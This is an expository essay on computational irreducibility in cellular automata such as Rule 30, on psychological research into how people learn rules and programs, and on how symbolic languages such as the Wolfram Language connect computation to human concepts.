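*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) still saves some work by combining k steps of a rule into one. A table computed in advance lists, for every possible block of 2k + 1 cells, the state of the middle cell k steps later, so each pass along the row advances the pattern by k steps. The table quadruples in size with each extra step, so the best k grows only like log n. The total work falls from about n² to about n²/log n, if each table look-up counts as one operation however large the table is. In practice the gain is tiny. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for 27 steps would take up 4.5 petabytes and would need about 60 years to overtake ordinary well-optimised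 code.

The method works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton, so if irreducibility meant that no saving was possible, none of them would be irreducible. Wolfram had expected that someone could get below n² steps for Rule 30's centre column. His prize question is about a much larger saving, to fewer than about n steps.

Almost nothing has been proved about the minimum work needed. Wolfram points out that nearly all known lower bounds on computational work are just the time needed to read the digits of n, which is about log n. Even this bound is unproved for Rule 30's centre column. If the column eventually alternated with period two, which Condrey could not rule out, the last binary digit of n would determine every sufficiently distant cell. So the work needed to find the nth cell could in principle be anything from a few steps to about n²/log n.

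Some results exclude simple kinds of shortcut. In the column next to the centre of Rule 150, the nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros, so a machine with a handful of states can compute the cell by reading the digits from last to first. Nersissian used the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column to show that any machine of this kind would need at least 8,191 states to produce the column. A machine that large could still exist, but it would hardly be a short explanation.

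Formulas for the diagonals of Rule 30 also become unwieldy. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* examines a series of formulas that, written out in full, have 105 terms at index 20, 3,979 at index 36, and 64,939 at index 44. By comparison, running the rule for 44 steps takes only about 2,000 cell updates. The formulas might have a more compact form.

The OR in Rule 30 that creates the product term has also helped people prove results about the rule. If Rule 90 starts with two black cells, one on each side of a white centre, the centre stays white forever. This cannot happen under Rule 30. Condrey shows that if all the initial black cells lie within w places of the centre, the centre column keeps its initial colour for at most w + 2 rows. The proof uses the fact that when one input to an OR is 1, the other input doesn't affect the output.

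The main evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible is therefore that searches for a shortcut have failed. Besides his statistical tests, Wolfram has tried enumerating simple programs and using neural networks, and neither found one. This is decent evidence that no easy shortcut exists, but the powers of 3 show that a complex-looking pattern can have an unexpected one.

### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can have pockets of reducibility, which are features that a shortcut can predict. For example, the diagonals near the edges of Rule 30 repeat, whether or not its centre is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if life or consciousness arose through an irreducible process, people might be unable to understand it, because understanding a process means predicting its outcome or at least anticipating it intuitively. This would follow only if every question about an irreducible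 process were hard.

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for pockets systematically by coarse-graining the elementary cellular automata, that is, by replacing blocks of cells with single cells that carry less information. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a block size N and divide the row into blocks of N cells.
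2. Choose a translation that gives each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks a colour, with at least two blocks sharing a colour.
3. Look for a new rule for these colours such that one step of the new rule always matches N steps of the old one. Translating the starting row and then running the new rule must give the same result as running the old rule and then translating.

To test a translation, one goes through all patterns of three neighbouring blocks. If two patterns have the same translation before the N steps but different ones afterwards, no new rule can work, and one has to try another translation or block size. Here are some that succeed:

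| Rule | Block size | What the translation keeps | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | whether the two cells match | Rule 150 |
| 146 | 3 | whether all three cells are black | Rule 128 |
| 184 | 2 | the number of black cells | a rule with three colours |
| 110 | 5 | whether the block is 01010 | Rule 0 |
| 110 | 6 | nearly everything | a rule with 63 colours |

Rule 184, the easiest to interpret, is a simple model of traffic in which black cells are cars, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the three colours correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, apart from some effects at the edges of jams. The coarse rule describes how jams move without tracking every car.

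Israeli and Goldenfeld found a translation for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right, or black and white, swapped. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, so the failures are not all among the most complex rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the computing power to find the remaining translations, and argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

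Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search for translations between elementary rules much faster. There are 65,534 non-trivial two-colour translations for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven, which is too many to try. They assign colours to the blocks one at a time and abandon a partial translation as soon as it leads to a contradiction. They searched every pair of elementary rules up to blocks of seven and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 difficult rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

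A coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information. The first is detail that has no effect on later blocks. For example, if two different blocks always have the same effect on what follows, merging them loses nothing about the long run. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could remove 1,131 of Rule 110's 4,096 block patterns this way. The second is detail that does matter to the original rule. In Rule 146, changing a single block can start a disturbance that spreads without limit, but the coarse description stays the same if the block was not all black before or after the change. Simplifying a complex rule into a simple one requires discarding this second kind of detail.

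Not all of the 240 successes are therefore explanations. Rule 0 turns every cell white, so coarse-graining Rule 110 to Rule 0 shows only that the block 01010 never appears after the starting row. As Song and Grochow point out, any coarse-graining to Rule 0 amounts to finding a block that never occurs. The version of Rule 110 with 63 colours keeps much more detail, but its table needs 63³ = 250,047 entries, compared with eight for the original. Of the examples above, the traffic model comes closest to an explanation, because its coarse colours match concepts people already have.

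### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is meant to explain why irreducibility should be common. It states that almost every process that is not obviously simple is computationally equivalent to a universal machine. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram applies the principle to human observers too. He argues that natural systems seem complex to people because human minds are computationally no more powerful than those systems, so people cannot predict what the systems will do faster than the systems do it.

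Even if the principle is true, irreducibility does not follow from it directly. Two machines that can compute the same things may need very different amounts of time for the same task. A universal machine can also behave simply. Rule 110 is universal, but if every cell starts white, every cell stays white. Inferring irreducibility from equal sophistication also requires assuming that a system uses its full computational power in the case one wants to predict.

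The principle is not a theorem, and phrases such as "not obviously simple" have no exact definition. Wolfram answers that evidence for it has accumulated. He can point to the universality of Rule 110 and to a prize he offered in 2007, which led within months to a proof that a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. But among the 256 elementary rules, he lists only Rule 110 and three simple transformations of it as known to be universal. He thinks the principle strongly suggests that Rule 30 is universal too, but concedes there is no obvious way to prove it. Proofs for other systems build a computer out of recognisable moving parts, and Rule 30 does not seem to have any. Wolfram Science's website for the prize, *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, even says that Rule 54, which is usually placed in class 4 along with Rule 110, is more likely to be non-universal.

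There are also levels between the simple and the universal. In the mid-1950s, Albert Muchnik and Richard Friedberg independently constructed problems that no program can solve but that are easier than the halting problem, because a machine with access to all the answers to one of these problems still could not solve the halting problem. The word "almost" in Wolfram's principle allows for exceptions like these, which were constructed deliberately. But whether the principle holds then depends on how rare such cases are among the systems people actually come across, and nobody has a measure of that.

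We can also infer little about typical inputs from universality. It guarantees that for any given computation, some starting row makes the system carry it out. For a universal automaton, no procedure can decide for every starting row whether the pattern will eventually die out, since this is a form of the halting problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld infer from Rule 110's universality that it is irreducible, and in their longer paper they treat irreducibility and undecidability as the same thing. This standard for irreducibility is much weaker than Zwirn and Delahaye's, under which Rule 110 remains an open case. Wolfram accepts that we can't infer anything from universality about a particular starting row or about how long a particular result takes to compute. Even a proof that Rule 30 is universal would therefore not settle his prize questions about the pattern it grows from a single black cell.

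Finally, people often do not need exact predictions. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can still predict the air's pressure and temperature very well. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since an irreducible system may have a simple theory at the scale people care about.

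Wolfram allows that one can predict an irreducible system to a limited extent, which he calls "superficial reducibility". Israeli and Goldenfeld object that he draws no clear line between superficial and true reducibility. Without one, it is hard to say what would count against the claim that a system is irreducible. The disagreement is partly about which questions matter. Someone who wants to know the pressure in a room can ignore the paths of the molecules, but no known coarse description helps to find the billionth cell of Rule 30's centre column.

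## Which programs human minds can grasp

The traffic version of Rule 184 is easy to grasp because its concepts are familiar. But people can find a rule hard even when they know every concept in it, and psychologists have long studied why. Their experiments use rules that are tiny compared with most programs, which lets them measure difficulty directly by counting people's errors.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

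In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn categories of objects with three features, each of which has two possible values. Suppose the objects are drawings that are large or small, dark or light, and round or square. There are eight such drawings, and 70 ways to choose four of them as members of a category. Many of these are the same problem with the features swapped or reversed. Only six types are really different:

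| Type | Example of a category | Feldman's formula length | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | large | 1 | 1 |
| II | large and dark, or small and light | 4 | 4 |
| III | small and square, or light and round | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of: small, light, square | 6 | 5 |
| V | small unless dark and round; large only if dark and round | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of: large, dark, round | 10 | 10 |

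People found Type I easiest and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. To learn the Type I category, a person only has to notice size. In Type VI, half of the large drawings belong and half don't, so size alone doesn't help. Knowing two features doesn't help either, because whether a drawing belongs still depends on the third.

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman proposed that the difficulty of learning a category depends on the length of the shortest logical formula for it. The formula may use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. Listing the four members one by one takes twelve mentions. The shortest formula for the Type I category is the single word "large", but the shortest Feldman found for Type VI has ten mentions.

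He tested this on 41 types of category, covering every case with three or four features and two to four members. The 215 participants saw pictures of "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each category, the screen showed all the members above all the other amoebas. A category with four members stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. The participants then saw every amoeba again in random order and judged whether each one belonged to the category.

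Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller of the two groups was labeled "examples", although a category and its opposite have formulas of the same length. This may explain an old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". Logically, both separate one of the four combinations of two features from the other three, but the examples are the smaller group for "large and dark" and the larger group for "large or dark".

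Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Within single families of categories, length alone explained between 37% and 98%, but some families contain only three or four types, and a straight line can easily fit so few points. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond such logical categories. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, reported that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of regular and irregular two-dimensional categories.

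The table of an elementary cellular automaton defines a category of the same kind. Its eight objects are the patterns of three cells, and its members are the patterns that produce a black cell. Rule 90's table is of Type II, Rule 30's is of Type V and Rule 150's is of Type VI. So people should find Rule 150's table harder to learn than Rule 30's, although there is a shortcut for computing Rule 150's distant rows and nobody has found one for Rule 30's centre column. How easily a person learns a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether they can understand the result of applying it a million times.

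### Objections to formula length

Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and Feldman used methods that do not always find it. In 2006 the psychologist Ronaldo Vigo pointed out that some of the six types have shorter formulas than Feldman's. The Type III category above needs only four mentions, the same as Type II, yet people find Type II easier. The corrected lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found.

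The lengths also depend on which logical operations are available. If XOR is allowed, the Type VI category and its opposite need only three mentions each, the same as Type V. People still find Type VI harder, which suggests that XOR is not one of the basic operations they reason with. The choice of language makes little difference for long descriptions, but with formulas this short, translating between languages can add more length than the whole formula.

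Other psychologists doubt that concepts are rules. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and others used such judgements to argue that membership in a concept comes in degrees and rests on similarity. According to prototype theories, a person compares a new object with a typical member of the concept, while according to exemplar theories, the person compares it with many remembered cases. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most contemporary theories rest on stored exemplars and give simplicity surprisingly little role.

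Similarity alone does not explain the six types, however. People find Type IV harder than Type II, even though Type IV members resemble each other more, which should make the category easier. If neighbours are drawings that differ in only one feature, each member of a Type II category has one neighbour in the category, while Type IV members have one and a half on average. Exemplar theories can account for the result by assuming that people learn to ignore irrelevant features, such as shape in the Type II example. Feldman objects that such models have many adjustable parameters and so offer no simple explanation.

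The two views are also partly compatible. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2008) modelled a learner who considers many possible rules at once and gives shorter ones more weight. An object that satisfies nearly all the likely rules is a clear member, and one that satisfies only some is a doubtful member, so the concept is graded even though each rule is exact.

### Learning as a search for short programs

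Formulas about features cannot express counting, repetition or order, but programs can. Many cognitive scientists have therefore extended Feldman's idea to programs. They suppose that the mind has a language of thought, made up of basic operations and ways of combining them, and that people learn a concept by searching for a short program in this language that fits the examples. Suppose someone sees that 5, 2, 9 becomes 9, 2, 5 and that 1, 7 becomes 7, 1. "Reverse the list" fits both cases. A table of the two cases also fits, but it is longer and gives no answer for a third list.

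Such a search quickly becomes impractical as the programs get longer. In 2024 Joshua Rule and colleagues studied this problem with 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, which people had to work out from examples. Their computer model searched among "metaprograms", programs that revise other programs, instead of going through programs one by one. A single step could therefore turn a rough first guess into a much better one. The model matched people's performance more closely than competing models did and needed far less searching.

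Stanislas Dehaene's research group in Paris has tested the idea on memory and perception. In a 2021 study by Samuel Planton and colleagues, people heard or saw sequences made of two items and had to detect an occasional wrong item. The researchers described the sequences in a small language of repetitions and alternations, in which ABABABAB has a short formula and an irregular sequence has a long one. People missed more errors in sequences with longer formulas and rated those sequences as more complex. A simpler model, based on how often one item follows another, explained some of the results, but adding formula length clearly improved the predictions.

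The same year, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among several four-sided shapes. French adults, kindergarten children and adults in Namibia without formal schooling all made fewer errors when the shapes were regular, like squares and rectangles, than when they had no equal or parallel sides and no right angles. Baboons that had learned the task did not show the effect. People may therefore have a preference for shapes with short descriptions before they go to school, and other primates may lack it.

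In all these studies, the researchers choose the basic operations. A program that reverses a list is very short if "reverse" is one of them and much longer if it isn't. A good fit between program length and difficulty is evidence that people compress what they learn and gives some indication of which operations they use, but it does not establish that the brain stores anything like a program.

### The human window

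A short program can still be hard for a person to use. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, thought that a program suits human understanding only if it balances demands on memory and calculation. He called the class of such programs the "human window", as recounted in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022).

Rule 30's centre column shows how a program can require too much calculation or too much memory for a person to grasp. The rule's table takes almost no memory, but using it to find a distant cell takes far too much calculation. A printed list of the first million cells requires no calculation, but nobody could memorise it. Rule 90's shortcut requires only modest amounts of memory and calculation.

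Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the idea into two conditions, which they call the cognitive window. The conditions apply to logic programs, which consist of clauses such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". The predicates here are "grandparent" and "parent". A learning program can build clauses from templates like "X is P of Y if X is Q of some Z and Z is R of Y" by replacing P, Q and R with predicates.

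One condition limits how many possible programs a learner can search through. For a program P and a group of people H, the limit is

B(P, H) = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where

- m is the number of templates,
- j is the largest number of conditions after "if" in any template,
- p is the number of predicates,
- n is the largest number of clauses in P that everyone in the group can comprehend.

A template with j conditions has 1 + j gaps, one before the "if" and one in each condition. Each gap can take any of the p predicates, so m templates give m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. A program with n clauses makes that choice n times, so there are (m × p^(1+j))^n possible programs. If the machine's program comes from a larger set than this, Ai and colleagues predict that people who study an explanation of it will do worse than people who study only examples.

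In a game experiment with four templates, two conditions and two predicates, the student participants could manage four clauses, which limited them to 4⁴ × 2¹² programs, or about a million. Other participants managed two clauses, which limited them to 1,024 programs.

These numbers add less than they seem to. If the machine's program has N clauses and uses the same templates and predicates, the same formula with N in place of n gives the size of its set, which exceeds the limit exactly when N is larger than n. The condition therefore means that an explanation does harm if it has more clauses than people can take in. Ai and colleagues also didn't measure n independently, but inferred it from what participants wrote in the same experiment.

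The other condition is that applying the program must take less work than applying one that solves the same problem with the fewest basic predicates. Otherwise, the explanation should bring no benefit. Each symbol a person has to handle counts as one unit of work. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 units, one for the word "board" and one for each of its nine squares. Finding a legal move takes 34 units: 12 for the question, which contains a board and an unknown result, 21 for the answer, which contains two boards, and 1 for noting that the search succeeded. A program's total covers everything that comes up while it runs, but the 2022 version limits how many items count, to represent limited working memory.

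A sum of this kind measures the total work, not how much a person must keep in mind at once. A long calculation can be easy if, at each step, the person can forget the one before.

### When learned programs help people, and when they harm

In 1988 Michie also proposed calling a learning system "ultra-strong" if people who study what it has learned then perform better than people who study only the data. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) made this criterion measurable by defining a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy when they apply it to new cases after briefly studying it.

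In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming each saw a family tree and programs for four relations (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor). The letter p replaced the name of each relation. For half of the students, meaningless symbols also replaced "father", "mother" and the people's names. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to say what relation it described.

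Participants who named the relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. For "grandparent" they averaged 6.6 out of 7, against 5.0 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor" the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. This doesn't prove that finding the name helped, because someone who understands a program will be better at both naming the relation and answering the questions.

Length was a poor guide to difficulty. Written out in full, "great-grandparent" takes eight clauses, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers, while "ancestor" takes only four. Yet the students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and 4.2 on "ancestor". The ancestor program refers to itself, because an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to work out how many times to apply the definition. Fatigue may also have lowered the score, since "ancestor" always came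 last.

A helper predicate that means "parent" shortens the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three. Muggleton and colleagues found only weak evidence that this helped students (p = 0.09), and only among those who saw meaningless symbols and did not have to name the relation until after the questions.

Their second experiment disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented kind of chemistry. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition a learning program produced. So people can understand some concepts that they cannot find themselves, at least in the time an experiment allows.

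An explanation can also do harm. In the 2020 study, people learned the Island Game, in which two players take turns occupying nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. A learning program had produced rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. To win in two, for example, the player should create two "pairs" and leave the opponent with none. A pair is two territories of a winning set whose third territory is still free. With this rule, the player doesn't have to think through every reply.

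The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores in a first test. Half practised on example positions with the right answers, and the other half also saw explanations based on the learned rules. The results varied with the length of the win:

| Positions | What the rule requires | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | no less work than the simplest solution | none found |
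| Win in two moves | few clauses and less work | better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | seven clauses, though less work | performance fell (p = 0.005) |

The pattern fits the cognitive window. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the rule for winning in three moves and then made mistakes with it. The benefit for two moves is less secure, because a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when testing three kinds of position. A student sample was too small to confirm either effect, with only two people in one group. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect.

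Many people also could not say what they had learned. In another part of the online sample, people who had seen the explanations gave 37 descriptions of their strategy for two-move wins, and only two were of high quality.

The 2022 study tested whether the order of lessons matters. Participants without a programming background learned two tasks with fruits of unknown weight, which they could compare on a balance. In one task they merged two rows that were already in order, and in the other they sorted a jumbled row. Merging is a step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. A learner who already has the concept "merge" can express merge sort in three clauses, choosing from eight predicates. A learner without it needs five clauses, choosing from six. If we count only one choice of predicate per clause, there are 8³ = 512 possibilities with the concept and 6⁵ = 7,776 without it, so the search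 should be easier for people who learn merging first.

Among the 79 participants in the analysis, those who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). Explanations of merging made no significant difference to the scores in either task. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first had lessons on merging between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of this timing.

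Some participants seem to have discovered efficient methods on their own. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, 2 made comparisons resembling merge sort at least once during practice, and 9 did so in the test. With explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 to 13 out of 20. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis covered many strategies and the paper presents the most striking changes.

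### Working memory, paper and practice

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that its limit is seven items, give or take two. Later work, notably by Nelson Cowan, puts the limit nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. One early program for learning chess endgames followed Miller's figure and limited each definition to about seven clauses. Chess experts had struggled to understand the large decision trees that other programs produced, so there was good reason to keep definitions short.

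These items are "chunks", and what counts as one chunk depends on what a person knows. The digits 149162536496481 are too many to remember separately, but someone who recognises them as the squares of 1 to 9 has to remember only that. A good concept therefore frees working memory, which may be why people who can name a relation also use it well. When Muggleton and colleagues first tried out their material on 16 computer science students, about a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that their writers had named the programs before answering, without being told to.

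Writing things down removes much of the memory limit for someone who only wants to follow a program. A person who extends the Rule 30 picture by hand looks at three cells, writes down the result and can then forget it, so the only remaining obstacle is time. But having the information in view isn't always enough. In the family experiment, students saw the program and the family tree again with the questions, so they did not have to memorise them, but many still failed on "ancestor".

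A diagram can let people see what they would otherwise have to work out. On a noughts-and-crosses board, the winning sets are straight lines. The Island Game has the same underlying rules, so a program that plays one game can play the other after a change of labels, but a person has to check islands and resources to find the winning sets. Ai and colleagues switched to this disguised version because most people were already reasonably good at the ordinary game, which left little room for improvement. Practice may explain part of the difference in difficulty, since most adults have played noughts and crosses before.

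In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) counts language among humanity's "cognitive prostheses", tools that extend what minds can do, and notes that people use these tools to develop better ones. The experiments described here are little help in studying this process, because they last about an hour and test one person at a time. The limits they found, of two or four clauses, apply to newcomers who have seen a few examples. A mathematician who spends years on a problem, with paper, computers and colleagues, works under very different conditions.

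Long practice can improve memory greatly, but the improvement may be narrow. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised remembering digits for more than 200 hours. At the start he could repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and by the end he could repeat almost 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear groups of digits as running times, which he arranged into larger groups. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could remember only about six.

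## How symbolic languages connect programs to concepts

The student who learned to remember almost 80 digits did it by turning them into running times, and he had no such vocabulary for letters. A formal language gives its users a shared vocabulary for a whole subject. It also has fixed rules for rewriting expressions, so a person can write down a problem and work through it line by line without keeping the meaning of every symbol in mind.

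### From Leibniz to programming languages

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a *characteristica universalis*, a symbolic language in which people could write any thought and settle disagreements by calculation. In a 1679 version, he assigned numbers to basic concepts and multiplied them to form compound concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", understood as "rational animal", is 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2.

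Wolfram argues in *Stephen Wolfram on the Quest for Computable Knowledge* (2009) that Leibniz had the right idea but lived a few hundred years too early for the technology. But besides the technology, Leibniz's plan needs a complete list of basic concepts and an agreed way to build every other concept from them, and nobody has produced either.

Algebraic notation had a narrower aim and succeeded. In the ninth century the mathematician al-Khwarizmi asked, in words, which square amounts to thirty-nine when one adds ten of its own roots. In modern notation this is x² + 10x = 39. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x + 5)² = 64, so the positive solution is x = 3. Al-Khwarizmi completed the square too, but he had to describe every step in prose. In the late sixteenth century François Viète began to use letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones. With this idea, one can solve every equation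 of the form x² + bx = c at once:

x = −b/2 + √(b²/4 + c)

For positive c, this one line replaces infinitely many worked examples, and a person can rearrange it without knowing what x stands for.

Early computer programmers, like al-Khwarizmi, had to write out calculations step by step. To calculate (A + B) × C, they wrote separate instructions to load A, add B, multiply by C and store the result. Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, let them write the formula almost as in algebra, and a compiler translated it into machine instructions. The computer still carried out the same kinds of steps, but people could read a program without following each of them.

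### One form for everything

A programming language describes operations on data inside a computer. Wolfram's *What Kind of a Thing Is the Wolfram Language?* describes a computational language that is also meant to cover planets, cities and chocolate chip cookies, and therefore needs a much larger vocabulary. The core of a typical programming language has a few tens of built-in functions, while Wolfram's *History of Science Technology QA December 10 2025 Transcript* (2025) puts the number in the Wolfram Language at about 7,500, up from 5,600 in 2019.

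Wolfram considers his language the only full-scale example of its kind. He argues that an ordinary programming language with good libraries and a database is not equivalent, because libraries only supply functions to call, without a coherent way to represent ideas. Experiments could test whether this coherence helps people understand programs, but Wolfram's evidence is mainly his own experience designing and using the language.

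The coherence comes from writing everything as a symbolic expression, which is a name followed by other expressions in square brackets. The formula a + b × c is written Plus[a, Times[b, c]], which can be drawn as a tree with "Plus" at the top and a branch for each part. The Wolfram Language uses the same form for data, code, graphics and documents. A name such as x can stand for itself, whereas in most programming languages it has no meaning until it has a value. An expression can therefore refer to the planet Jupiter as well as the number 7.

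The names of functions are expressions too, as Wolfram's *Functional Operations* explains, so one function can operate on another. NestList, for example, applies any function f again and again and keeps all the results:

NestList[f, x, 3] = {x, f[x], f[f[x]], f[f[f[x]]]}

If f doubles a number and x is 1, the result is {1, 2, 4, 8}. If f is one step of Rule 30 and x is a row with a single black cell, the result is the first four rows of the Rule 30 picture. The name describes the repetition, which is all the two cases have in common.

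Since the beginning, Wolfram has looked for well-defined pieces of computation that people want to do many times and given each a definite name (*Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, 1993). A new name can change what people do. In Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*, Wolfram gives the example of the word "table". Before the word existed, people had to talk about flat surfaces and legs. Once they had it, they could think in terms of tables and started to furnish their surroundings with them.

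### A short program, read line by line

Wolfram uses Roman numerals to show how to turn an ordinary question into a program. He asks how efficient they were, and compares the length of each Roman numeral with the length of the same number in modern digits:

```
Histogram[
  Table[
    StringLength[RomanNumeral[n]] / IntegerLength[n],
    {n, 1000}]]
```

The easiest way to read the program is from the inside out:

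- `RomanNumeral[n]` writes the number n in Roman numerals. For 188, it gives CLXXXVIII.
- `StringLength` counts the letters, of which there are 9.
- `IntegerLength[n]` counts the digits in 188, of which there are 3. The ratio is therefore 9/3 = 3.
- `Table`, with `{n, 1000}`, does this for every n from 1 to 1,000 and puts the ratios in a list.
- `Histogram` draws a chart of how often the different ratios occur.

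A reader can follow the program, predict part of the chart it produces and explain the prediction, using concepts most people learn at school. Up to 1,000, each modern digit needs at most four Roman letters, as in VIII for 8, so no ratio is above 4. The lowest ratio is 1/4, for 1,000, which has four digits but only one Roman letter, M.

The program answers a narrower question than the English one. It defines "efficient" as "short" and ignores, for instance, how hard it is to multiply with Roman numerals. It also counts every number equally, although people write some numbers far more often than others. Wolfram tries to correct for this by using the numbers in Wikipedia's article on arithmetic, a method he admits is rather naive, and he has to leave out 0 because the Romans had no numeral for it. Anyone who writes such a program has to make choices that the English question leaves open, but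 other people can then see those choices and disagree with them.

### English as the way in

Wolfram does not expect people to know all 7,500 names. His question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, which opened in 2009, translates short questions in everyday English into symbolic expressions before it calculates anything. *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 2019) gives "density of tungsten" as a typical phrase. *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (Wolfram, 2016) describes how the system converts "nyc" into an expression for New York City, with its legal borders. If someone types "ny", the system first interprets it as New York state, but the user can see this and choose the city instead.

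In 2019, Wolfram thought English became impractical for describing more complicated programs. While writing exercises for a textbook, he knew what he wanted to express in code, but his English descriptions of the harder exercises read like legal documents. In the discussion that Edge published with Wolfram's talk, the physicist Frank Wilczek suggested that people might not need code, because they could just tell a sophisticated artificial intelligence what to do.

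People now commonly use language models to write long programs from English descriptions, so Wilczek's suggestion looks stronger. But Wolfram also argued that people need a precise version to check how the computer interpreted their request, and this remains true however good the translation gets. They can only do this if they can read the result. A person can easily spot that "New York state" is a mistake, but may miss an error in a thousand lines of generated code.

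A formal language also can't make people's wishes precise if those wishes conflict. In the same discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed to proofs that no system for granting mortgages can satisfy several intuitive standards of fairness at once. Writing the standards as code may expose the conflict, but people still have to decide which standard to give up.

### Wolfram's case for a bridge

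People cannot run long computations in their heads. According to Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, a symbolic expression therefore both gives the computer something to evaluate and represents a thought for the person. He argues that this form suits human minds because sentences also consist of phrases inside phrases. As long as the nesting isn't too deep, a reader can deal with one part at a time. A network with loops is harder because the reader has to keep track of several lines of thought at once.

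However, a tree structure is not enough to make a program readable. Combinators, which are more than a century old, are symbols with simple rules for rearranging whatever follows them. Two of them, S and K, are enough to write any program:

- S x y z becomes x z (y z).
- K x y becomes x.

Even the program that returns its input unchanged takes some decoding. It is S K K, because S K K x becomes K x (K x), which becomes x. Combinator expressions are also trees, yet Wolfram calls them almost impenetrably difficult for most people and suspects they are in some sense beyond any mind like ours. But people can work through small examples, so the difficulty may come largely from having no familiar names for the larger pieces. This would also explain why he names his functions with English words.

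When Wolfram's company first offered functions that operate on other functions, many users found them obscure, but he has seen such constructs become familiar. He finds that people usually need months or years of specific cases before they can use the general form, and that they then learn one level of abstraction at a time. This supports the more hopeful view that education can close part of the gap between computation and human concepts, though the evidence is one designer's impression of users who chose to learn his language.

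### What a name saves

We can measure part of the benefit of a name by counting symbols. Suppose a pattern of 20 symbols occurs ten times in a program. Writing it out each time takes 200 symbols. Defining it once under a one-symbol name takes 21 symbols, and using the name ten times takes 10 more, for a total of 31. If the pattern occurs only once, the name makes the program longer:

| Uses | Written out | With a name |
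|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 40 | 23 |
| 10 | 200 | 31 |

A pattern of L symbols that occurs n times takes nL symbols without a name and L + 1 + n with one. Naming a long pattern saves symbols from the second use, but a pattern of two symbols has to occur four times before a name saves any.

Many useful patterns vary from use to use. If one symbol changes, the definition can leave a gap for it, and each use consists of the name and the missing symbol. The definition now takes 22 symbols and the ten uses take 20, for a total of 42, still far below 200. NestList has three gaps, for the function, the starting point and the number of steps.

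Counting a name as one symbol leaves out the information needed to pick it from the vocabulary. Picking one name from a vocabulary of 32 takes 5 bits, while picking one from 7,500 takes about 13 if all are equally likely. Each added name therefore slightly increases the number of bits needed to pick any other, and people also have to learn it. Giving common names shorter codes can reduce the number of bits needed, but a name that hardly anyone uses remains a burden.

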